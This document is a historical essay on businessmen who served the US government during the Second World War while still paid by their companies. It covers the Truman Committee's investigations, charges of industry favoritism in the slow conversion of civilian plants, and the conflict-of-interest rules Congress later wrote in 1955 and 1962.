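The investment figures support Mark Wilson's argument. The government paid for 97 percent of the construction in the synthetic rubber industry and 85 percent in military explosives. It often built and equipped plants for private companies to run. The economy could also draw on millions of idle workers, and unemployment fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to 670,000 in 1944. Tassava likewise stresses the federal government's leadership in preparing for war. But the government spent some money badly, financing factories in 1942 that it could never have supplied with workers or raw materials, and the useful factories still needed people who knew how to run them.

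Gropman doubts that American war production was a miracle. Industrial production grew by 25 percent from 1941 to 1945, compared with 53 percent in the peacetime years from 1921 to 1925. That comparison is a little unfair, because war production was already falling in 1945. If both periods end a year earlier, wartime growth is slightly higher, at 45 percent compared with 38 percent.

More importantly, Gropman argues that the country could have produced more, and sooner, if Roosevelt had given someone real authority. Knudsen never controlled civilian production. Nelson had wide powers on paper, but other agencies could appeal over his head to the President. In May 1943 Roosevelt finally created the Office of War Mobilization, which could settle disputes between all the agencies, and put James Byrnes in charge. Byrnes was a former senator and Supreme Court justice who knew little about industry.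 He started with a staff of ten, and his decisions held because everyone knew Roosevelt would back them.

This explains well why 1941 went so badly, and it matches what happened to Baruch's predecessors in 1917. It explains the boom less well, because output had already grown enormously by the time Byrnes took over, and it peaked six months later. Gropman also thinks Nelson was partly to blame, for being too mild and giving away powers he could have used, so the problem was not only the weakness of the office.

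### What the executives could have done in other jobs

The fairest test is to ask what would have happened if the same men had stayed at their companies or taken an ordinary government salary.

Contractors did most of the manufacturing, so the borrowed executives would have done that work just as well by staying at their companies. The car industry made more than half of the country's aircraft engines and accounted for about a fifth of all its war production. The executives who ran these plants needed orders, metal and usually a government-financed factory, but they didn't need government jobs. Many of them worked for a fixed fee of around 5 percent of the estimated cost.

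Officials had to allocate supplies themselves, because a contractor deciding whether the Navy or the synthetic rubber program got the next batch of valves would have been rationing its own customers and competitors. Those officials did not all have to come from industry. The automotive engineers and the Steel Committee made their main contributions to the Controlled Materials Plan as advisers, and a government could get advice like that without giving anyone a permanent position.

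It is harder to say whether the same executives would have come on a federal salary. Some, like Knudsen and Nelson's purchasing experts, did move into the armed services. But private pay probably mattered most in 1940, when the country was at peace and an executive who gave up his company salary might have found the emergency over in six months. After Pearl Harbor, patriotism was a much stronger motive and the government could hire people faster. Nobody tested this, and historians often identify the WPB's businessmen by their old companies without saying who was paying them, so it is impossible to compare the output of executives on company pay with that of executives on federal salaries.

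The borrowed executives can reasonably take some credit for planning new factories in 1940 and 1941, finding capacity such as the strip mills that could roll steel plate, and scheduling components. Businessmen in the War Production Board (WPB) also helped design the Controlled Materials Plan, along with military officers and British officials. The executives cannot take credit for the public money, the idle workers, or the discovery that the production targets were impossible. They share the blame for the priority ratings system and the auto industry's late conversion to war production.

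None of this is enough to estimate how many months, if any, borrowed executives saved. If they did speed up the war effort, they probably did so mainly before Pearl Harbor, when production figures were still poor. A factory that Knudsen's staff helped start in 1941 might not have reached full output until 1943.

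## Did they favour their own companies and industries?

There is fairly good evidence that borrowed executives were slow to issue orders that would hurt their industries. There is much less evidence that they steered business to their own companies, though historians do not seem to have tested this properly. Critics at the time called both favouritism, and some of the accused probably thought they were being fair.

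An official steers business to his company when he uses his post to get it a contract, a priority rating or a batch of copper that an equally good competitor does not get. The files would usually contain the proof, such as his signature on a decision about his own firm, or a price higher than a rival's. With good enough records, a researcher could also check whether companies did better after lending an executive to the government than similar companies that lent nobody.

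Protecting an industry is harder to see than favouring one company, because no single company has to gain. An official can do it by delaying or weakening an order that would hurt the whole industry. In 1941 and 1942, the most unwelcome orders were those to stop making civilian goods such as cars and refrigerators. If an official knew that the military needed the factories and still held back such an order, that would be strong evidence of protection, especially if officials from outside the industry had acted faster in similar cases.

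An official who honestly shares his industry's outlook may delay the same order. He may have spent his career making refrigerators, know what can go wrong when a factory switches to machine guns, and think the people demanding a quick change are reckless. If he were just as cautious about closing typewriter factories, where he had nothing to lose, that would be a sign of sincerity.

Conflicts of interest and narrow views need different remedies. Recusal can stop an official from ruling on his own company's application, but it does little about an honest official with a narrow view. He needs colleagues willing to argue with him and a boss who listens to them.

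### Cars and aluminum in 1941

American carmakers built nearly 3.8 million cars in 1941, slightly more than in 1940. In the spring of 1941 Knudsen, the former General Motors president, agreed with the companies to cut production by a fifth, starting in August. In July Leon Henderson, an economist who then ran the price control agency, called for cutting it by half. Their agencies settled on cuts that would deepen over the following months, and production stopped in February 1942.

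So an official without ties to the industry, facing the same shortages, wanted to go much further than Knudsen, who came from General Motors. That counts against Knudsen, but he had a reasonable argument. Military orders did not yet fill the car plants, and Chrysler had waited months for blueprints and an order before it could start on tanks. If the plants had shut down early, many workers and machines would have stood idle.

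In December 1940, Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers had suggested a compromise: pooling the industry's idle machines and workers to build fighter planes. People later remembered this as a call to rip out the assembly lines a year before Nelson did. *Debate; Reuther Plan*, an article about the dispute, points out that the original plan covered only idle capacity. It also criticizes management for trying to drown out the union with publicity instead of admitting that Reuther had a point. Once conversion was under way, the industry invited columnists to Detroit to watch the factories making up for lost time. The columnists could learn little from this haste in early 1942 about why the companies had moved so slowly in 1941.

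Cars were only one of the companies' two reasons for resisting Reuther. Roland (1942), in *Guthrie Resignation Shows Bosses Can't Plan Production*, a comment in the Trotskyist newspaper The Militant, argued that managers opposed the plan because they did not want unions planning production at all. Roland was hostile to the companies, but he was probably right that this was one of their reasons.

The evidence that the car industry stalled is therefore stronger than the evidence that its men in Washington helped it to stall. OPM could have pushed the companies harder, and for most of 1941 it did not. The delay would fit with Knudsen protecting the industry, but it would fit about as well with him believing that the companies knew their business best.

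The aluminum shortage had a different cause, which was that officials relied too heavily on a supplier's assurances. When rearmament began, the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the country's only producer of new aluminum, the main material in warplanes. Alcoa said it could supply enough, but by 1941 the country was badly short. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, told the Truman Committee that if the United States lost the war, "it may be because of the recalcitrance of the Aluminum Company of America", a remark Time called startling even for him.

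Alcoa had an obvious reason to play down the need for more aluminum plants, because a competitor that started up with government help in 1941 would still be there after the war. But Ickes was accusing the company, not an official who had come from it. Stettinius, who was in charge of raw materials in 1940, came from steel, so Nelson's later rule against men heading the branch for their own industry would have made no difference. The government depended on one company for its knowledge of aluminum, and it would have had the same problem if every official had been a career civil servant.

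### Robert Guthrie's resignation

Robert Guthrie, chief of the WPB's textile, clothing and equipage division, made the best-known accusation from inside the agency. He resigned in March 1942, when Nelson had been in charge for about 60 days. Time cited the resignation as one example of how much in Nelson's organization was "still in a mess".

According to Time's *U.S. At War*, Guthrie said that the WPB's dollar-a-year men in general were slowing all-out conversion. His charges went well beyond textiles and mainly concerned the industries under the Consumers' Durable Goods Branch, which dealt with long-lasting household products.

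At the end of 1941 an OPM official told a House committee that converting 15 durable goods industries even halfway might add $3.9 billion worth of weapons a year, about 15 percent of the rate of war production in January 1942.

Nobody at the top of the WPB disputed the need to convert. Nelson had a study showing that the country could meet Roosevelt's targets for planes, tanks and antiaircraft guns only if many plants switched from peacetime goods, and in early February he set aside the next six months for the job. Typewriter makers had just agreed to make guns, according to the defense agencies' bulletin *Victory* (1942). A few days later Nelson told a conference of trade editors why industry had to convert, and Philip Reed, the head of the Bureau of Industry Branches, explained how. The WPB published both talks as *Converting Industry* (1942). Guthrie's quarrel was therefore with the speed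 of conversion and the men carrying it out.

Reed's position shows how hard it was to keep conflicts of interest out of this work. He was chairman of General Electric, which made refrigerators and other household appliances. Nelson's rules barred appliance executives from heading the appliance branch, but Reed supervised all the branches. His conflict of interest does not show that he held anything back. General Electric was also a major military supplier, and a company like that could replace much of its lost civilian business with war work, so it had far less to fear than a firm that made only refrigerators.

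Roland gave a different account of the resignation. He wrote that Guthrie was protesting against uncooperative owners of textile mills and leather goods factories, not against anyone in the government. This is hard to reconcile with the Senate and House reports on the affair, since the official descriptions of both refer to Guthrie's charges about dollar-a-year men. Roland also had a political reason to play down the role of individual officials, since he wanted to blame capitalism as a whole. But he reasonably expected large firms already profiting from war production to cooperate readily, and firms threatened by shortages to resist in any way they could. The threatened firms would have encouraged any official who wanted to go slowly.

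The WPB issued many of its toughest orders in the months after Guthrie left. *Victory* reported that the WPB told manufacturers in April to stop making sewing machines by June 15, and that on May 5 it ordered thousands of plants to stop using iron and steel in more than 400 common products, from tubs to pie plates, though it allowed limited production for another 90 days. By July 8 Nelson considered the job of cutting civilian production nearly finished.

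Nelson therefore kept roughly to the six months he had allowed. This weakens the charge that the dollar-a-year men were blocking conversion but does not refute it. Guthrie was complaining about the first two months, and his resignation and the investigations that followed may have helped to speed up conversion. Nelson's timetable also began only after Pearl Harbor, when the country had already lost most of 1941.

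Truman's committee took up the case in *National defense. Investigation of national defense program* (1942), which dealt with how the dollar-a-year men handled conversion, particularly in consumer durables. Time reported that the committee renewed the criticism of these men. The House Military Affairs Committee separately examined the resignation and Guthrie's accusations. Its chairman, Andrew May of Kentucky, submitted its report as *National defense. Investigation of national defense program, interim report* (1942).

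The Truman Committee's support makes it hard to dismiss Guthrie as a disappointed employee. The committee had investigated the defense program for a year and had criticized dollar-a-year men in January, before he resigned. That earlier criticism also means the committee was not a neutral judge. The slow pace of conversion alone does not show whether the men running the program were protecting their industries or honestly thought that faster conversion would do more harm than good.

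The Economist offered an explanation that fits both possibilities. On March 28, within weeks of Guthrie's resignation, it complained about British businessmen in government posts. A man whose life "has been and will be in the trade", it said, would naturally hesitate to take a painful step and would "see the pain more clearly than the necessity", as quoted in Time.

The words "has been and will be" describe two problems. A man's past in the trade shapes how he sees it, even if he has retired. His future in the trade gives him a reason to avoid making enemies there, a problem specific to borrowed executives. If a government hires only people who have left their companies for good, it removes the second problem but not the first.

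The British complaint also suggests that the trouble did not come from anything peculiar to the American system. Britain had been at war for two and a half years by then and was in far greater danger than the United States, yet The Economist thought British businessmen were hesitating.

### Who got the contracts

Critics who suspected the executives of favouring their own companies usually pointed to how few firms got most of the work. From June to December 1940, the armed services awarded more than $11 billion in prime contracts (those made directly with the government). Twenty firms got 60 percent of this money, and 100 firms got 86.4 percent, according to the official history of the War Production Board, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020).

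A wartime report quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Is small business hurt by industrial mobilization* (2020) found that 56 of the country's 184,230 manufacturing establishments had received more than 75 percent of Army and Navy contracts. About 6,000 others had prime contracts and roughly 4,000 had subcontracts, which left more than 174,000 with neither. The report blamed the people running the war programs, who were "drawn almost exclusively from the ranks of big business".

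The historian Paul Koistinen also attributes the concentration to who held power. In his view, large corporations and the military formed an alliance that dominated the war economy, with corporate executives running the civilian agencies and the armed services buying from the biggest companies. Gropman replies that only those companies could do the work.

Gropman's argument is strong for the most complicated products. Few companies could build a bomber or a battleship, and no procurement system would have made a machine shop with 40 workers able to do so. It is weaker for simpler goods. The argument is also partly circular, because the government often paid for the factories and tools that made a company capable of the work, and it could have given more of them to smaller firms.

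But even if small firms got too little work, the dollar-a-year men were not necessarily to blame. The official history puts much of the responsibility on Army and Navy buyers. After repeated investigations, these officers knew they were personally responsible for the contracts they placed. They thought a big firm was more likely than many small ones to deliver on time, and they were unlikely to get into trouble for choosing General Motors. Executives at the Advisory Commission had some influence because they helped approve contracts in 1940, but the services chose the suppliers.

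The WPB sometimes helped small firms at the expense of large ones. In 1942 it ordered that, after July 31, only the 250 or so plants of companies with annual sales of $2 million or less could continue normal production of stoves and ranges. Another 92 larger plants had to switch to war work, as Time reported. An official who wanted to protect the big stove makers is unlikely to have given their customers to smaller rivals. But the order would have made the contract figures seem to favour large companies more, because it moved those companies into military work and kept the small ones out of it.

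Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf name four people in the war's notable contracting scandals: a political operative, an Army Air Forces general, a senator and a congressman. None of them was a dollar-a-year man. The general, Bennett Meyers, secretly owned a company that supplied aircraft parts. The congressman, Andrew May, had submitted the House report on Guthrie's accusations and later went to prison for taking bribes from a munitions business. These four cases are weak evidence about the many executives who were never caught up in a scandal, some of whom may have helped their firms without leaving a trace. But the cases of Meyers and May show that keeping businessmen away from contracts still left the contracts within reach of other people with something to gain.

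### Looking for favoritism in the numbers

The most careful statistical study of who got war contracts, *The arsenal of democracy* (Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf, 2018), examined whether the Roosevelt administration sent them to the states that mattered most for winning the 1944 presidential election.

They first estimated how much each state mattered. From elections for president, senator and governor between 1932 and 1943, they worked out each state's usual Democratic vote and how much it varied. They then simulated the 1944 election a million times. In each simulation they changed military spending in one state at a time by $2.7 billion, or about $1,000 per person in a state of average size, and checked whether this would have changed who won the presidency. The share of simulations in which it did was the state's "pivot probability". Nobody knows exactly how many votes a war contract wins,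 so they repeated the exercise under 33 combinations of assumptions.

They then compared contract spending per person in the 48 states with the pivot probabilities and with the number of manufacturing and aircraft workers per person in 1939. Existing manufacturing capacity alone explained more than 60 percent of the differences in spending between states. Under the most plausible assumptions, a state's electoral importance was essentially unrelated to how much it received. They found no burst of spending before the election and no significant advantage for states with members on the key military and appropriations committees.

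This is good evidence that electoral politics did not drive the contracts, but it does not show whether officials favoured their own companies. A contract for a factory in Detroit counts the same in a comparison of states whether it went to General Motors or to a small local competitor. Officials who favoured large, established manufacturers would have sent most of the money to states that already had a lot of factories, as would officials who cared only about efficiency. Rhode and colleagues say it is unclear whether putting executives in charge of the agencies led to self-dealing.

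*Fiscal Multiplier*, a paper on the wartime economy, describes private coordination before the war between the government and business leaders, many of whom were major shareholders in their own firms. This shows that they had the opportunity to favour their own firms, but not that they took it, because the government needed to talk to them either way.

Researchers have directly studied companies' political connections in a later war. After the attacks of September 2001, American defense contracts rose from $170 billion in fiscal year 2002 to $212 billion the next year. A study described in ProMarket used this sudden increase to examine whether political connections affect how much a company receives. In *The Lion's Share*, Ağca and Igan found that firms that lobbied received about a third more in defense contracts than firms that did not, and they found similar patterns for campaign contributions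 and connections through board members. They warn that their data cannot show whether the connections caused the extra contracts.

These ties are also weaker than the tie between a company and an executive on its payroll who works inside the government. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for the Second World War. It would require a list of which companies lent executives, when, and to which branch, matched with each company's contracts and allotments of scarce materials. The companies that lent executives were often among the largest in their industries and would probably have won more contracts anyway, so the fairest test would be whether a company's share grew after its executive arrived in Washington and shrank after he left.

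## What held them to account, and why did Congress tighten the rules?

The main outside check on the wartime executives was a Senate committee that started work nine months before Pearl Harbor. Most of the legal limits came in 1955 and 1962.

### How the Truman Committee worked

Harry Truman was a little-known senator from Missouri when he proposed the committee in February 1941. Congress had recently voted $10.5 billion for defense, and he had driven about 10,000 miles around the country to look at the results. At Fort Leonard Wood, a new Army base in his home state, he saw building materials lying in the rain and snow and hundreds of men "standing around collecting their pay", as HistoryNet recounts. According to Time's *Billion-Dollar Watchdog*, he had already awarded $60 million in public contracts as a county judge, which in Missouri is an administrative job.

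The Senate approved the committee unanimously on March 1. Its mandate covered the buying and building of nearly everything for national defense, from munitions and ships to factories and camps. Truman kept it away from military strategy. A congressional committee had harassed Lincoln's generals during the Civil War, and Robert E. Lee joked that its work was worth at least two divisions to the Confederacy, according to *The Truman Committee*, a short history of the founding.

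The committee began with five Democratic senators, two Republican senators and a budget of $15,000. By the fall of 1941 it had $50,000. Over seven years it spent less than $1 million, according to the Levin Center's *Harry Truman and the Investigation of Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in WWII*. In that time it held 432 public hearings and about 300 closed sessions, heard nearly 1,800 witnesses and issued 51 reports, all of them unanimous. Members went through each report point by point in Truman's office and did not leave until they agreed.

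Unanimity made it hard for the administration to dismiss a report as partisan, but it may also have kept the senators away from subjects that would have divided them. The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program* notes that critics accused the committee of avoiding complaints about racial discrimination by military contractors. They also accused it of playing politics when it cleared a senator who had allegedly accepted a swimming pool from a war contractor.

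The staff was tiny at first. Hugh Fulton, a former federal prosecutor, ran it as chief counsel. He recommended what to investigate and reviewed every report. In May 1941 he hired Herbert Maletz, a 27-year-old lawyer, at $2,000 a year. Maletz later described the work to Hess (1969) in *Judge Herbert N. Maletz Oral History Interview*.

One of his cases concerned tank lighters, the boats that carry tanks ashore. Andrew Higgins, a New Orleans boatbuilder, told senators in a closed session that the Navy had chosen a poor design of its own. Fulton sent Maletz to check. Maletz searched the Navy's files, including highly classified ones, interviewed Marine Corps officers and rode in one of the Navy's boats during an exercise. After about four months he drafted a report, which Fulton revised and the committee adopted. After seeing the report, the Navy reversed its decision and relied mainly on the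 Higgins boat.

Newspaper coverage brought in letters from the public, and some of these started investigations. A carpenter's letter led to a criminal conviction in Newark. Maletz ignored about six letters, scribbled on a scratch pad, from a steel plant foreman who said his company was faking tests on steel for ships. A colleague later followed them up and found that the foreman was right.

The committee could issue subpoenas, according to the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview* with Tolan, but it often didn't need them. Maletz found the War Production Board (WPB) very cooperative. William Batt, a ball-bearing executive and senior WPB official, gave Maletz all his files, and Nelson's liaison officer kept the committee informed of what was happening inside the agency. General Somervell of the Army was much less helpful.

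Many accounts credit the committee with saving $10 billion to $15 billion. The Levin Center reports that people believe this figure and cites a 2012 magazine article for it, but gives no calculation. It itemizes only one saving, an estimated $250 million from the committee's advice to let the Army Corps of Engineers manage military housing projects. The U.S. Senate Historical Office says only that the committee saved "billions."

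The committee may have saved $10 billion to $15 billion if officials who feared an investigation wasted less. That would have paid for two or three months of military production at the rate of late 1943. The figure is best treated as a guess, because nobody can measure the waste that was prevented. It also has little to do with borrowed executives, since the best-documented waste and fraud involved contractors.

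Maletz thought the committee's greatest achievement was this fear of investigation, which he believed made agencies more efficient. He was not a neutral judge, though he was probably at least partly right. But fear could also make officials too cautious. It was one reason Army and Navy buyers preferred large companies, although Truman had wanted small firms to get more of the work.

### Truman against Nelson, January 1942

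By January 1942 the committee had turned to the dollar-a-year men. It took testimony on them in hearings it published as *Investigation of national defense program* (1942). At some point Fulton's deputy assigned Maletz to investigate them. Maletz recalled that Truman was especially critical of Philip Reed, the General Electric chairman who later supervised the WPB's industry branches.

The committee's annual report that month argued that a company could gain from lending an executive even if he never did it a favor, so its case did not depend on proof that anyone had cheated. At the Office of Production Management (OPM), these men had to approve every important contract, so contracts had to fit their ideas about business. *The Truman and Vinson Reports* (Glotzer, 1942), an article in a Trotskyist journal, quotes the committee's list of those ideas at length. According to the list, the executives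 naturally believed that only large companies could do defense work and that there was no time to consider small ones. They also believed that producers of scarce materials should not have to expand if this might leave them with too much capacity after the war, and that large companies should not have to convert plants that were earning good profits from civilian goods.

The committee had some evidence of companies behaving in ways this outlook would excuse. It found that copper, lead and zinc producers had held back from increasing output to get higher prices. The three largest carmakers had made about $431 million in the first nine months of 1941, compared with $408 million in 1940.

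This argument explained the slow conversion of 1941 without assuming a conspiracy. The committee's claim that the men "subconsciously reflect" the conclusions they had reached as managers was also hard to answer, because no executive could prove that he didn't. Newspapers complained that the report generalized too much and should have named individuals.

The committee's remedy was for the men to cut their ties with their companies and live on government pay. Howe (1942), in *What the Truman Report Revealed*, pointed out that this followed poorly from the committee's own reasoning. A steel executive who resigned would still think like one, and he would still be dealing with the kind of company "by whom they naturally expect to be employed in the future", in the committee's words. Howe was a socialist who wanted to abolish private ownership of industry, but his objection is a good one even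 if one rejects that alternative. Resignation would still have done some good, because a company cannot stop a former employee's pay or order him home.

Testifying on January 28, Nelson argued that the men were irreplaceable and that he could not expect them to give up their private incomes for government salaries of about $10,000. He also complained that the committee was frightening off businessmen he badly needed, according to a press caption from that day held by the Truman Library (1942).

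Nelson's argument was strongest on timing. The United States had been at war for seven weeks, and people who worked in the steel and machine tool industries had much of the knowledge the government needed about them. If Nelson had demanded resignations and a third of his executives had left, he would have had to replace them in the months when the WPB was deciding what every major factory should make. Leaving those jobs vacant might have done more damage than keeping even strongly biased officials in them.

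But nobody had tested how many would have left, and some executives had accepted federal salaries even in peacetime. Nelson's complaint about frightened businessmen was weaker, because any serious investigation frightens some of the people it covers.

Time called the quarrel "a hopeful sign" because arguments inside OPM had usually ended without settling anything. The committee could investigate and recommend but could not dismiss anyone, and it let the men stay.

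The committee still got some of what it wanted. On the day he testified, Nelson announced his two rules on executives' own companies and industries. He also gave up OPM's power to clear military contracts, which removed the committee's most specific complaint. Maletz believed Roosevelt created the WPB in direct response to the committee's report, and the U.S. Senate Historical Office also credits the committee. The timing fits that account, but OPM's failures were so obvious by then that Roosevelt might well have replaced it anyway.

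The committee returned to the subject in June 1942, three months after Robert Guthrie resigned from the WPB over the slow conversion to war production. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, the committee concluded that dollar-a-year men could not escape a "subconscious gravitation to their own industries", and it suggested that their loyalties had delayed war production. By then the WPB had issued many of its toughest orders restricting civilian goods.

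### The WOCs of the 1950s

By 1950 Truman was President and the country was fighting in Korea. Like Nelson before him, he needed people who understood industry. The Defense Production Act, which became law that September, allowed him to employ "persons of outstanding experience and ability without compensation", known as WOCs. His *Executive Order 10182* let the heads of the agencies carrying out the Act appoint WOCs, but not delegate that power. It also exempted WOCs from several conflict-of-interest laws.

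The man who had led the attack on dollar-a-year men gave their successors a clearer legal footing than the WPB's executives had. OPM's Council had simply declared that executives could stay on their companies' payrolls.

The fighting in Korea ended in July 1953, but the government kept using WOCs. Many worked in the Business and Defense Services Administration, a Commerce Department agency that dealt with industry and maintained mobilization plans. Nelson had argued that he could not do without his executives in the middle of a war. That argument was much weaker in peacetime, when an agency could take six months to find a salaried employee.

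Emanuel Celler, a New York Democrat who chaired the House Judiciary Committee and its antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on July 25, 1955. They dealt with possible conflicts of interest among the WOCs and focused on this agency, according to the committee's published record, *WOC's and Government Advisory Groups* (1955). Celler's chief counsel, Herbert Maletz, had searched the WPB's files for Truman 13 years earlier.

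An antitrust subcommittee had good reason to be interested, because when an executive on loan from one company meets advisers from its competitors, they can plan the country's defense or discuss prices, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which.

Congress amended the Defense Production Act on August 9, only two weeks after the hearings began, so the hearings were probably not the only reason. The Act had expired on July 31, and Congress had to renew it to continue the mobilization program, which was a convenient opportunity to add conditions. The same amendment cut back antitrust protection for companies that cooperated at the President's request. New agreements qualified only if they concerned military equipment, and the Attorney General had 90 days to review the old ones. Celler's subcommittee held more hearings from October to December.

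### What the 1955 amendment required

In 1950 the President had written the detailed rules on conflicts of interest. In 1955 Congress wrote its own into section 710(b) of the Act. The U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1955* (1955) set these conditions:

1. Full-time, salaried employees were to do the work as far as possible, and WOCs were to fill only advisory posts.
2. An agency could give a WOC any other kind of post only if the job required outstanding experience and ability that it could not get from a full-time, salaried person.
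3. The head of the agency had to avoid conflicts between a WOC's duties and private interests, again as far as possible.
4. On policy matters a WOC could only advise. A full-time, salaried official had to make the decision.
5. A WOC could not negotiate or sign a government contract with his own employer, or with any firm in whose profits or contracts he had an interest.
6. He could not decide, or make a recommendation on, an application by any of these firms for relief or assistance.
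7. While he served and for two years afterward, he could not help anyone press a claim against the government on a matter he had been responsible for.
8. He could accept private pay for his government service only from the company that employed him at the time of his appointment.
9. The head of the agency had to certify in writing that the appointment was necessary, that the job required outstanding experience and ability, that this person had them, and that the agency had been unable to find a qualified person on a full-time salary.
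10. The agency had to publish the WOC's name, post and employer in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The WOC had to publish the names of all companies in which he was an officer or director or had a financial interest, including any he had given up in the previous 60 days, and report changes every six months.
11. At least every three months, the chairman of the Civil Service Commission had to survey the appointments and report to the President and a joint committee of Congress.

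The government could also pay a WOC's travel costs and up to $15 a day while he was away from home.

Conditions 5 to 8 carried criminal penalties. Congress exempted WOCs from the old conflict-of-interest laws, but anyone who broke one of these conditions lost the exemption. Condition 8 settled the legal question about company pay, at least for people serving under this Act. A WOC's employer could keep paying him, but a trade association or a second company could not pay him as well.

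The fourth condition departed furthest from the WPB's practice. Philip Reed had supervised all the industry branches on a dollar a year. Under the 1955 rules he could have advised on how fast to convert appliance factories, but a salaried federal official would have had to decide. The condition was the only firm rule on the list that addressed the committee's 1942 complaint that the men favored a whole industry and its way of thinking. The bans on contracts and applications covered only firms in which the WOC had a stake.

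There were still ways around the rules. A salaried official who knew little about an industry might sign whatever his adviser put in front of him, as some of the WPB's figurehead branch chiefs presumably had. The agency head who wanted to appoint someone also certified that nobody else was suitable. And a WOC had to publish the names of his investments but not their size, so readers couldn't tell whether he held $500 of stock or $500,000.

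In November 1955 President Eisenhower put the new rules into effect with an order reproduced in the National Archives' *Executive Orders* (1955). The order again let only agency heads make these appointments. The policies remain in the U.S. Code, under *Employment of personnel*. The amendment also authorized an executive reserve to train people in advance for emergency posts.

### The 1962 law

The 1955 rules applied only to people working under the Defense Production Act. In October 1962 Congress replaced the general conflict-of-interest laws with new sections of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal criminal code. It has amended those sections several times since.

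Section 202 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines a special government employee (SGE) as someone the government appoints to do temporary work, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any period of 365. Before 1962, an expert who advised the government for a few days a year could fall under much the same criminal laws as a career official. The new category allowed Congress to give part-timers lighter rules. But an unpaid official is not automatically an SGE. If an agency appoints an executive to work without pay for the whole year, he is a regular employee.

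Section 208 is the main rule on recusal. *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), from the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), explains that officials must stand aside from a "particular matter" if it would have a direct and predictable effect on their own finances or on certain interests that the law treats as theirs. These include the finances of an official's outside employer and of any company with which he has arranged a future job, so a loaned executive's company counts even if he owns none of its stock.

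An official can take part anyway if he gets a waiver beforehand. According to the text published by NIH, he must fully disclose the interest, and the person responsible for his appointment must decide in writing that it is not large enough to be likely to affect the integrity of his work. A separate kind of waiver exists for SGEs who sit on federal advisory committees. According to the guidance in *18 U.S.C. § 208*, ethics officials often combine waivers with recusal, granting a waiver for general policy and requiring recusal when the matter involves a specific company. This is close to the line Nelson drew in 1942, and it leaves the same gap, since general policy may be worth more to a company than any single contract.

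Section 208 is stricter than Nelson's rule in that it can cover a decision that does not name the official's company. It would probably have kept John Biggers, the glass executive at OPM, out of any decision on car production, since fewer cars would have meant fewer sales of car glass. But his superiors could have given him a waiver, and in the rush of 1941 they might well have.

After officials leave, Section 207 permanently bars them from contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence it on any matter involving specific parties in which they took a substantial personal part. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility during their last year. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old department on any subject, unless they were SGEs who served fewer than 60 days in the year before leaving, according to the U.S. Code.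 The one-year rule identifies most senior officials by their rate of pay, so it fits poorly with people who take no pay.

Under these limits, an executive can still return to his company. They mostly restrict contact with the government, so he can generally also advise his colleagues behind the scenes on how to approach the agency he just left, as long as he doesn't reveal confidential information.

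Section 209 replaced the 1917 law on outside salaries. The current text, in OpenJurist's *18 U.S.C. § 209*, makes it a crime for an official to accept a salary from anyone but the government "as compensation for" government work, or for anyone to pay it. State and local governments are still exempt, as they were in 1917. Officials may stay in a former employer's pension or health plan.

Subsection 209(c) exempts from the ban all SGEs, paid or unpaid, and anyone who serves without compensation, "whether or not he is a special Government employee". An executive could therefore work in Washington full-time for three years while his company paid his entire salary, and neither he nor the company would break section 209.

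The exemption exists mainly for practical reasons. An adviser who works for the government 40 days a year has to earn a living on the other days, and a full-time official with no federal salary needs another source of income. If the ban applied to them, the government could get unpaid help only from people like Baruch, who could live on their own fortunes.

But the exemption doesn't address the New York City Bar committee's objections to outside pay, which apply more strongly to an executive paid entirely by a company than to one who gets a small supplement. For exempt officials, Congress relied mostly on recusal under section 208, which only works if somebody knows the official's interests and makes him stand aside.

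Section 209(c) also lacks most of the 1955 conditions. It does not require a certificate that no salaried person was available, an entry in the Federal Register or a salaried official to make policy decisions. The old ban on voluntary service means an agency must still find legal authority for the unpaid appointment. The 1955 conditions apply if the agency uses the Defense Production Act, but they may not apply if it uses another law.

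### The checks available in 1941

None of these later rules restrained the people who ran war production. In 1941 and 1942, Truman, Nelson and others relied on checks they could set up quickly: a small committee with access to the files, rules that Nelson announced, and a general counsel who refused to let executives bring their own lawyers. These checks worked best on narrow factual questions, such as which boat was better, and less well on the pace of conversion, because an investigator would have had to prove how fast an honest official would have moved.

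Congress could have imposed some of the 1955 conditions in 1941 with almost no loss of time. For example, OPM could have published Biggers's letter about his tie to Libbey-Owens-Ford the week it arrived, instead of leaving Truman to press for such information that fall. Reserving policy decisions for salaried officials would have taken much longer, because OPM would have needed enough of them who understood steel, copper and machine tools, and in 1941 nearly everyone who did worked for a company.

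## What were the alternatives to borrowing executives?

Besides giving people from industry offices in Washington while their companies paid them, the United States has tried three other ways to use their skills. It has paid their employers to do the work where they already were, made them military officers, and signed them up years in advance to be called in when an emergency came.

### Contracts that left the experts in their laboratories

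Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization. In June 1940 he persuaded Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee, a small group of scientists with its own money for weapons research. A year later it became part of the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also headed and which added medical research.

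Bush left most of the scientists in their universities and company laboratories and bought research from their employers. A weapons project usually went through these steps:

1. The Army or Navy described a problem, or one of Bush's own scientists proposed an idea.
2. A panel of specialists in the field, such as radar or explosives, judged whether the idea was worth trying and which laboratory could do it best.
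3. The Committee reviewed the panel's recommendation, and Bush approved it.
4. A separate business office under Irvin Stewart, the agency's executive secretary, negotiated the contract.

Because OSRD had its own budget, it could develop things the military had not asked for. One was the DUKW, a truck that could drive out of the sea and up a beach. Army officers showed little interest until a DUKW rescued a stranded Coast Guard crew in a storm off Cape Cod in December 1942.

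The contracts were loose by government standards. A laboratory typically agreed to investigate a problem and report what it found, because nobody could specify a device that did not yet exist. OSRD repaid the actual costs, on the principle that a contractor should neither profit nor lose. It generally added about 50% of the project's wage bill for a university, and 100% for a company, toward overhead such as buildings, heating and administration.

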